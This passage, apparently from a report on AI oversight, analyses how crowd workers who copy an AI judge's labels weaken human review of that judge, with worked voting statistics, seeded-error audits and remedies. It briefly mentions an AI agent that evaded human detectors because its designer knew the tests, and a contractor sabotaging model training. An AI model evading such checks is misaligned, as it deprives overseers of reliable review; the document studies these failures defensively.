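The vendors rely on human reviewers to catch workers who use AI. An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI detectors such as GPTZero, which it calls unreliable, and not to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Reviewers should look at the overall pattern of someone's work for signs such as repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots, and tasks finished very quickly. They must also not tell a worker why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Zhang and colleagues base similar advice on their own agent, which went undetected because its designer knew the tests.

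Human reviewers make mistakes too. When two researchers read the answers to Xu and Malkin's survey, they accepted 11 participants who had been flagged for copying and pasting and suspected six who had not. Speed is another uncertain sign. Suspected AI users in that survey took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Most of the signs on the reviewers' list appear only in writing, so they help little with workers who only pick labels.

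### Workers who choose the worst answer

Cox also interviewed a contractor who had trained models for several AI companies and sometimes tried to sabotage them. This person chose between replies at random or picked the worst one, but doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of other people were rating too.

That may be true of a large training set. But in an escalation queue, only three people might decide a case, so each has much more influence. A worker who consistently sabotages cases is fairly easy to find, because scoring well below 50% on gold questions with two labels requires knowing the right answers. A worker who sabotages one case in ten would score about 66% instead of 70%, and the company would need hundreds of gold questions to notice. We can't tell from one interview how common sabotage is.

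### What to expect in an escalation queue

None of these rates comes from people deciding cases that an AI judge had escalated. That work resembles tasks with high AI use in several ways. The cases are hard and often long, and the pay may be good. A chatbot can read a conversation and a policy and suggest a label within seconds. Workers also apply the same policy every day, so one good prompt can automate most of the thinking, whereas someone on Prolific gets a different study each time.

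Other features suggest less cheating. A worker with an opinion can click on a label faster than they can paste the case into a chatbot. Workers on a steady contract risk losing it if they are caught. The material may also be confidential, as it is on Project Lily, where pasting a user's conversation into an outside chatbot would be a privacy breach as well as cheating.

Asking workers for short reasons, as suggested earlier, would give reviewers some text to examine, but it would also add writing, the part of the job for which people seem most inclined to use AI. A company could ask for reasons on a random tenth of cases, or have workers give them aloud.

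To see how much the rate matters, take the crowd from earlier that is right on 70% of escalated cases, where the AI judge is right on 60%. Suppose a share u of its labels comes from a chatbot that always gives the judge's answer. Those labels add nothing, so the gain from asking the crowd is

net gain = (1 − u) × 10 percentage points

The gain is 9.9 points at the 1% rate from the ChatGPT histories, so the company would hardly notice the effect. It falls to 6.7 points at 33%, the rate for summaries, and would be 1.6 points at the 83.7% that Xu and Malkin suspected on Mechanical Turk.

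The formula is too pessimistic if workers use a better model than the company does, because their chatbot will correct some of the judge's errors. But the company could buy those corrections directly for much less, and it would know they came from a machine. The formula is too optimistic if workers save the chatbot for the hardest cases, where they would otherwise have disagreed with the judge most often. The formula also treats each label separately, although the company will usually combine several.

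## Combining answers when workers share the AI's errors

Companies usually collect several answers to each escalated case and keep the label most workers chose. In the painkiller case, two votes for "unsafe" beat one for "acceptable". Majority voting is simple and requires no information about the workers, but it works well only if they tend to make mistakes on different cases.

The argument for voting goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Five workers who are each right 70% of the time, as in the leaflet example, produce a right majority when at least three of them are right:

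10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 83.7%

*Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that misleading evidence or a shared way of thinking can push people toward the same mistake even if they never talk. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured this in large sets of human judgments. Three people who labelled the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as independent people of the same accuracy would be. The ratio was 2.7 both for people judging emotions in video clips and for forecasters. Pairs of forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than pairs from different teams, so a company should probably hide workers' votes from one another.

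### Five workers who sometimes copy the AI

Suppose the AI judge is right on 60% of escalated cases, and a worker who judges alone is right on 70%, whether or not the AI is right. Each worker copies the AI's answer with probability r and otherwise judges alone. A worker's chance of being right is then

when the AI is right: r + 0.7(1 − r)

when the AI is wrong: 0.7(1 − r)

With r = 0.3, these come to 79% and 49%. Putting each into the formula for a majority of five gives 93.4% and 48.1%. The second figure is the crowd's correction rate, since it covers the cases the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy is

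0.6 × 93.4% + 0.4 × 48.1% = 75.3%

| Copying rate, r | One worker's accuracy | Majority's accuracy | Correction rate | Spoiling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 83.7% | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 75.3% | 48.1% | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 67.8% | 23.5% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

At a copying rate of 0.5, the crowd lets through more than three-quarters of the AI's errors, compared with about a sixth for independent workers. The crowd still looks worth paying because its overall accuracy is almost 8 points higher than the AI's. Much of the loss from copying doesn't show up in overall accuracy because copying also stops workers from overturning the AI's right answers.

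With a better AI judge, copying its answers can make a crowd more accurate overall even though the crowd corrects fewer of the AI's errors. If the AI is right on 90% of the escalated cases, a crowd of five independent workers is still right on 83.7%, while a crowd of five who copy the AI half the time is right on 90.0%. But the copying crowd corrects only 23.5% of the AI's errors and is no more accurate than the AI alone.

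The calculation assumes two labels, equally accurate workers, and copying that doesn't depend on the case or on what the other workers do. *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (2019) uses a similar model, in which a copier takes each answer from another worker with a set probability. If all five workers copied on the same 30% of cases, the correction rate would be 58.6% instead of 48.1%, because the remaining cases would get five independent votes.

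The assumption that workers do as well on the AI's errors as on other cases is probably too optimistic. In the wildlife experiment, people working without the AI's prediction were right on only about half of the photographs the AI got wrong. If workers start at 50% accuracy, a copying rate of 0.3 lowers the correction rate to 23.5%. But if workers copied on only 1% of cases, which is the share of Prolific submissions made with ChatGPT's help, the correction rate in the main example would still be about 83%.

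### Why more votes may not help

As with the false claim about two drugs, adding votes makes the combined answer less accurate once each worker is right less than half the time. On cases the AI gets wrong, this happens when 0.7(1 − r) is below 0.5, so when the copying rate r is above 2/7, or about 29%. Twenty-five independent workers would be right on 98.3% of all cases. If they copied the AI half the time, they would be right on 62.4%, fewer than five workers who copied at the same rate, and would correct only 6% of the AI's errors.

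A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) shows that as a crowd grows, its error rate approaches the share of situations in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Here those situations are the 40% of cases that the AI gets wrong, so a very large crowd would return the AI's answer every time.

Unanimous votes are also less reassuring when workers copy the AI. As Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. If all five workers in the example give the AI's label, that label is right 99% of the time when they judge independently, but only 85% of the time when they copy at a rate of 0.5. Independent workers should disagree fairly often, so unusually little disagreement can be a warning sign of copying, although easy cases produce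 it too.

A company that keeps asking for opinions until it feels confident can go badly wrong when reviewers share a bias. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system which treats biased judgments as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. For example, several reviewers might approve the same choice between two chatbot replies because they all favour the longer one. In some conditions, asking another reviewer whether the existing label is right provides no information, but asking for a new label does. The paper's method jointly tracks whether the label is right and whether a shared bias supports it. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this reduced the combined cost of errors and checks by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking the two separately.

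### Weighting workers by their apparent reliability

A majority vote counts a careful pharmacist and someone clicking at random equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rate without knowing the right answers. They were working on patient records, but their method became a standard way to combine crowd labels. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes a version that alternates between two steps:

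1. Estimate the right label for each case from the workers' answers, giving more weight to workers who seem reliable.
2. Estimate each worker's reliability by comparing their answers with those labels, then return to step 1.

A majority vote can supply the first set of labels. The full method gives each worker a confusion matrix, a table of how often they choose each label for each true label, which distinguishes a worker who misses unsafe replies from one who flags too many. In a simple version with two equally common labels, a worker with estimated accuracy p gets a vote of weight ln(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 2.20 at 90% accuracy and 0.85 at 70%, so one worker at 90% outweighs two at 70% but not three.

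The method infers workers' accuracy from how often they agree with one another. This works well when their errors are independent, because good workers then agree by each getting the right answer. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) warn in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* that this inference "breaks down completely" when sources depend on each other. Workers who copy the same model also agree with one another, even when the model is wrong, so the method rates them as the best workers.

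Suppose two of the five workers always copy the AI and the other three always judge alone. This is a more realistic pattern than equal copying by everyone, given how few people accounted for most of the ChatGPT use on Prolific. A plain majority is right on 72.1% of cases and corrects 34.3% of the AI's errors, since all three independent workers must be right to outvote the copiers. The method then compares each worker with that majority:

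| Workers | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority | Weight of each vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copiers | 60% | 85% | 1.71 |
| Three independent workers | 70% | 69% | 0.82 |

After one round of weighting, the copiers' combined weight is 3.42, against 2.45 for the three independent workers, so the copiers win every disagreement. Accuracy falls to 60% and the correction rate to zero. In the next round, the copiers agree with the crowd's labels 100% of the time, giving them perfect scores. A company that used these scores to award bonuses or dismiss people would reward the copiers and lose the workers who were checking the AI.

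Agreement between workers still offers a clue. If the AI's labels were the truth, the three independent workers would be only 54% accurate, and any two of them would agree on about half the cases, but they agree on 58%. Jaffe and colleagues use patterns like this to find groups of sources with a common origin, then model each group as several versions of one source. Shared mistakes can also reveal copying, but *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that this stops working when people copy from a good source. A worker who copies an accurate chatbot is therefore harder to detect than one who copies a poor chatbot.

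*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score workers in which the company also labels the cases with a chatbot. The method compares workers' answers on cases that the chatbot labeled the same way. A worker gains points for agreeing with a colleague on the same case and loses points if their answers to two different cases match. Someone who copied the same chatbot would give one answer to all of these cases, so the gains and losses would cancel out. Someone who noticed real differences between the cases would agree with colleagues more often on the same case than on different ones. The method performed well on two datasets of subjective labels, but the cheaters were simulated, and it requires a chatbot similar to the one workers use. It may also fail against workers who judge a case first and then decide whether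 to copy.

### When the worker's chatbot is better than the judge

If workers consult a better model than the company's AI judge, the crowd's accuracy can rise. AI help can also make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, people with AI help during the task were more accurate, and a score for their shared errors fell from 47.1 to 25.7. But that score compares people with one another, so it doesn't measure whether they caught the AI's mistakes.

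The more errors a second model shares with the judge, the fewer of the judge's errors it can correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they improve.

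The pattern continues in newer models. When Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of chatbot replies, the models were 91% to 93% accurate. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A common formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

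where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. On a set of safety comparisons, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, less than the 71% that the three averaged individually.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. On the main dataset, the majority was right on 72.0% of items, although independent judges of the same quality should have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid-Skene weighting lowered accuracy to 70.7%. It helped slightly on another dataset, but not nearly enough to make up for the shared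 errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between models from a single company. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how similarly they arrange text, as measured by file compression. The pairs that differed most still shared more errors than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the pairs that differed least.

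People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people provides 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. However, he simulated the panels by drawing from pooled labels, and the same labels determined the right answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) studied forecasts of real events and found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. He cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. He found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to a forecasting website after ChatGPT's launch, but the site's users were skilled forecasters, and the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

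### More accuracy without a human check

Suppose all five workers copy a stronger chatbot that is right on 80 out of 100 escalated cases. The company's judge is right on 60 of them. The chatbot is right on 57 of those 60 and on 23 of the 40 the judge gets wrong. The two models' errors therefore have a correlation of 0.46, lower than the 0.56 for the three leading models.

| Source of the answer | Accuracy | Correction rate |
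|---|---|---|
| One independent worker | 70% | 70% |
| Five independent workers, by majority | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Five workers who all copy the stronger chatbot | 80% | 57.5% |

The chatbot is more accurate than one independent worker, but it corrects fewer of the judge's errors. On each of the 17 cases that the chatbot and the judge both get wrong, the company receives five votes for the wrong label, none based on a worker's own judgment.

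A company that only needs better labels can run the stronger chatbot itself before escalating anything. Workers would then get the cases that remain uncertain and would still need to judge those cases without a chatbot.

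## Testing whether the crowd corrects the AI

In the voting example, a crowd that often copied the AI judge still looked worth paying, so a company has to test for copying directly. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two ways to check human oversight. A checklist asks, for example, whether the overseers have had training and know that people tend to overtrust AI. An empirical test has them monitor the AI for a while and counts how many of its errors they notice and overturn. Workers who copy the judge could satisfy the whole checklist, so a company needs an empirical test. It can run one in five steps:

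1. Plant cases that the judge gets wrong and see how many the crowd gets right.
2. Give the same cases to supervised workers who have no AI.
3. Have experts judge random samples of both escalated and accepted cases.
4. Compare workers' answers with fresh answers from common chatbots.
5. Follow some overturned labels to see whether they changed what the system did.

### Planting errors

Ordinary gold questions can't expose copying if the judge answers them correctly, because a worker who copies the judge gets them all right, while an honest worker might get 70%. A seeded error is a gold question that the judge gets wrong, so a worker who copies the judge gets it wrong too.

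Some seeded errors come from past cases in which an expert found the judge's mistake, and a company can build others. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) uses a case from organic chemistry to describe a procedure for establishing the answer independently, keeping the verified version, and then introducing one known change. In a moderation queue, a pharmacist could confirm that a reply gives the right dose for a small child, and the company could then triple the dose. The altered reply is a seeded error only if the judge still labels it "acceptable", so the company has to run the judge on it, and again after each update to the judge. The judge's confidence should also be low enough to escalate the reply, since workers normally see only escalated cases.

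Errors planted for the test may be too easy to catch, as the wrong digits in Beck and colleagues' greenhouse gas figures were for most workers. The AI judge's past mistakes are probably more realistic. The test set also needs acceptable replies that the judge wrongly labels "unsafe". Otherwise, a worker who always presses "unsafe" will get a perfect score.

Regulators recommend similar tests. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, suggests regularly planting anomalies and measuring how quickly and accurately people respond, provided the test doesn't harm anyone. A planted overdose must therefore never reach a real user. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

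### Estimating how often workers copy

The company also needs to know how many seeded errors honest workers would catch. It can invite a random sample of the crowd to a supervised room, where they judge the same cases without a chatbot or the AI's label. Suppose these workers get 70% of the seeded errors right and the live crowd gets 49%. If live workers copy the judge on a share r of cases and otherwise do as well as the supervised group, then

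0.49 = 0.70 × (1 − r)

r = 1 − 0.49 / 0.70 = 30%

The formula applies to individual answers. Using the five-person vote results from the earlier example, 83.7% and 48.1%, would wrongly give 43%.

With 200 independent judgments from the live crowd, the 49% has a margin of error of about 7 points. If the 70% is exact, the copying rate is between roughly 20% and 40%. If the 70% also comes from 200 judgments, the range widens to about 18% to 42%.

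The judgments have to come from many workers to be independent. Suppose 20 workers judge ten seeded errors each, and some copy everything while the rest copy nothing. The range is then about 9% to 51%, because the result depends mostly on how many copiers are among the 20. A few people accounted for most of the ChatGPT use on Prolific, so it is better to give 200 workers one seeded error each. Identifying the copiers, however, takes several seeded errors per worker. An honest worker who is right 70% of the time would fail five in a row only about once in 400 times.

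Live workers might also do worse because they are careless or less skilled than the supervised group. To tell these explanations apart, the company can compare scores on similar cases that the judge gets right:

| What live workers do | Seeded errors | Similar cases the judge gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge as well as the supervised group | 70% | 70% |
| Copy the judge on 30% of cases | 49% | 79% |
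| Guess on every case | 50% | 50% |
| Judge for themselves, but less well | 49% | 49% |

Copying raises the workers' score on cases the judge gets right, while carelessness and weaker skills lower it. Subtracting their score on cases the judge gets wrong gives the copying rate, even if some workers also guess, as long as honest workers would do equally well on both sets of cases. The supervised group's scores can confirm that they do.

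These methods estimate how often workers' answers behave like copies of the judge's, but workers may use AI much more often than that. The stronger chatbot in the earlier example correctly answered 57.5% of the cases the judge got wrong. If workers used it on 30% of cases, they would get 66% of the seeded errors right, and the formula would give a copying rate of only 5%.

Seeded errors can't cover the hardest cases, because a company has to know the right answer to plant an error. Workers probably copy the AI more often on those cases, so their copying rate over the whole queue may be higher than the rate measured on seeded errors.

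### Auditing the cases the judge accepted

Experts can measure how often the crowd corrects errors that nobody planted. They should record their own labels before seeing anyone else's, so that they don't anchor on those labels too. If the judge is right 60% of the time, a random sample of 200 escalated cases will contain about 80 of its errors, and the crowd's correction rate on them will have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

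Reviewing only disagreements saves expert time but misses mistakes that the AI and the crowd share. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 records on which o3-mini or GPT-4o had disagreed with human annotators, and found the annotators wrong in 10 of o3-mini's 35 disagreements and 13 of GPT-4o's 31. Because it covered only disagreements, the review couldn't measure how often a model and the annotators had made the same mistake. Crowd workers in a fallback layer produce these shared mistakes when they copy the AI's wrong answers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

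The sample should include cases the judge accepted without escalating, because otherwise the company has no estimate of how many of them are wrong. In the earlier example, the judge got 450 of its 9,000 accepted cases wrong, so a random sample of 200 accepted cases would contain about ten errors. The company could then estimate only that the error rate is roughly 3% to 9%, or between 250 and 800 errors in total.

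The judge's confidence can make the sample a little more informative. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) sorted GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 test questions into bands by confidence and drew a random sample from each. The known answers stood in for human checks. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when each band's share of the sample matched its share of all answers. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. The error was 4.6 points when every band got the same number of checks, because too many went to small bands.

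A company can also check uncertain cases more often, provided every case has some chance of selection and the company corrects for the unequal chances. *Uncertainty scores available*, from the glide-py software documentation, simulates 2,200 chatbot conversations, 10% of which contain made-up information. The AI judge's labels alone gave an estimate of 4.7%, with a misleadingly narrow interval of 3.8% to 5.6%. Combining them with 183 human labels gave 8.8%, with an interval of 5.2% to 12.3%. The combined estimate was as precise as one from about 208 human labels alone, so the judge's labels replaced only about 25 human ones.

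### Comparing workers with fresh model answers

Seeded errors may miss workers who use a different chatbot from the one the company uses as its judge. To look for these workers, the company can run several popular models on the same cases and check whose answers match a model's unusually often. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of chatbot use than shared correct answers, especially when there are several possible wrong labels.

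The peer-comparison method of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, also uses a chatbot's labels to find such workers. They tested it on toxicity labels and on preferences between chatbot replies, replacing some workers with simulated cheaters, including ones who copied GPT-4. On the preference data, the method scored a real worker above a cheater 85% of the time, compared with 68% for Dawid-Skene scoring. Its advantage was smaller on the toxicity data.

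The company doesn't have to run the chatbot on every case, since chatbot labels for half the questions were usually enough to beat a version of the method that used none. But the method works best if the company picks the model the cheaters use, and some real workers scored below the average cheater. So a low score is a reason to give a worker more seeded errors, but not to dismiss the worker.

### Following a corrected label

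A correction matters only if the system acts on it. The auditor can pick 50 overturned labels at random and check whether the system removed the reply, changed the test score, or updated the label on the training example. Even if all 50 corrections took effect, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. The EDPS and the ICO both recommend keeping a log of overrides, which makes this check easier.

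The software's rule for changing a label can prevent most of the crowd's corrections. In the voting example with a 30% copying rate, a majority vote of five workers corrects 48% of the judge's errors. If the software changes a label only when all five workers reject it, the correction rate falls to 0.49⁵, or about 3%.

### When the reference labels copy the judge

Circular calibration means testing an AI judge against labels that partly come from the judge itself. Suppose a judge is 80% accurate, 30% of the "human" reference labels are copies of its answers, and the other 70% are correct. The judge agrees with all of the copies and with 80% of the rest, so its measured accuracy is

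0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 80% = 86%

Collecting more labels in the same way won't remove the error. It will only make the company more certain of the wrong figure.

Circular calibration also affects a formula that corrects for the judge's mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, estimate the true share of good responses as

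θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the share the judge calls good, q₁ is the share of good responses it recognises, and q₀ is the share of bad responses it recognises. The company estimates q₀ and q₁ from human labels, and the formula treats those labels as the truth. It still works if the share of good responses changes later, provided the judge's two recognition rates stay the same.

Suppose the judge recognises 80% of both good and bad responses. With 30% copied labels, and equal numbers of good and bad responses in the reference set, both rates appear to be 86%:

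| True share of good responses | Judge's raw figure | Corrected with accurate labels | Corrected with 30% copied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 90% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 26% | 10% | 17% |

The formula then removes only part of the judge's bias. It also shrinks differences between chatbots by a sixth, so one that is 20 points better appears about 17 points better. With 1,000 reference labels of each kind and a very large test set, the interval around the 83% estimate would run from about 81% to 86%, which excludes the true value of 90%.

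Copied labels can also make the judge look safer to use than it is. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction becomes unreliable when its denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is small. On a set of biology questions, using one model's recognition rates to correct another model's score led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. Fiedler recommends checking the denominator before trusting the result. In the example above, copying raises the denominator from 0.60 to 0.72.

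Threshold guarantees fail in a similar way. If 30% of the calibration labels are copies of the judge's answers, the measured disagreement is 70% of the judge's true error rate. A threshold that appears to meet a 10% target could then allow an error rate of about 14%.

Statistical methods can correct for workers' mistakes, but not easily for workers copying an AI's answers. As Choi and colleagues explain, the correction requires workers' errors to be independent of the AI judge's, given the right answer. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) relaxes this condition by allowing shared causes of error that the company has recorded. A company can record whether the page showed the AI's label, but usually not whether a worker privately asked a chatbot.

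Having trusted people judge a random sample directly is often simpler than correcting an AI judge's estimate. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model with an AI judge on text questions, and correcting the judge's estimate needed fewer human labels than a direct audit in only six. Lee and colleagues found no such advantage for any of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, though they did find one for a single judge on AlpacaEval.

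### Choosing a remedy

If the audit finds a lot of copying, the company can change who does the work or stop calling it human review. The table compares options for 1,000 escalated cases at invented prices. The judge is right on 60% of them. A lay vote costs $1, vetting adds 20% to that, and supervision doubles it. A specialist spends four minutes on each case at $120 an hour, which comes to $8, and is right 90% of the time.

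| Who decides | Cost | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | $0 | 400 |
| Five live workers who copy 30% of the time | $5,000 | 247 |
| Five vetted workers who copy 5% of the time | $6,000 | 171 |
| Five supervised workers who never copy | $10,000 | 163 |
| Five live workers, with a specialist if the majority overrules the judge | $6,900 | 231 |
| One specialist | $8,000 | 100 |

A vetted crowd looks like the best value among the lay crowds, but only if vetting really lowers copying to 5%. The evidence for vetted pools is fairly good, but it comes from surveys rather than escalated cases. Two-stage recruitment, which Celebi and colleagues recommend for online studies, could help if the first stage includes seeded errors. The company would have to pay people it doesn't invite back, and someone who behaves well in the first stage may start copying later.

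Supervised sites control private chatbot use most directly, and few people who took the earlier agent-detection tests in person failed them. But supervision doesn't give workers expertise they lack, and a site in one city may not have enough Malay speakers. In this example, supervision costs $4,000 more than vetting and removes only eight more errors, so it may be more useful for audits than for the whole queue.

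*WhoSaidIt* (2026) used a second, expert tier for a language-labelling project. Annotators judged first, the model's answers appeared afterwards, and an expert settled disagreements. Such a tier helps less when workers copy the judge, because the crowd and the judge then agree on most of the remaining errors. In the example, the specialist reviews 232 cases but never sees 208 of the errors. Sending the specialist every case where even one worker disagrees with the judge would leave only about 94 errors, but would cost around $11,400, more than having the specialist decide everything.

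Specialists do well in this example because it assumes they are right 90% of the time. A company could test that assumption by giving a few hundred escalated cases to specialists and lay workers and scoring both groups against the answers of a panel of other experts.

The company can declare the step automated, which is honest and costs nothing but leaves all 400 errors in place. That choice makes sense when the crowd's corrections aren't worth its fee. The EDPS warns against deploying systems that need frequent human intervention to work properly, so for high-stakes decisions the company may have to improve the judge or stop using it.

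The law may treat the step as automated for some decisions about people, whatever the company calls it. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Guidance cited in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), says an organisation can't avoid these rules by "fabricating human involvement". The ICO applies the same reasoning to recruitment, where it considers a decision solely automated if a manager merely rubber-stamps the rejection of candidates whom software has scored poorly.
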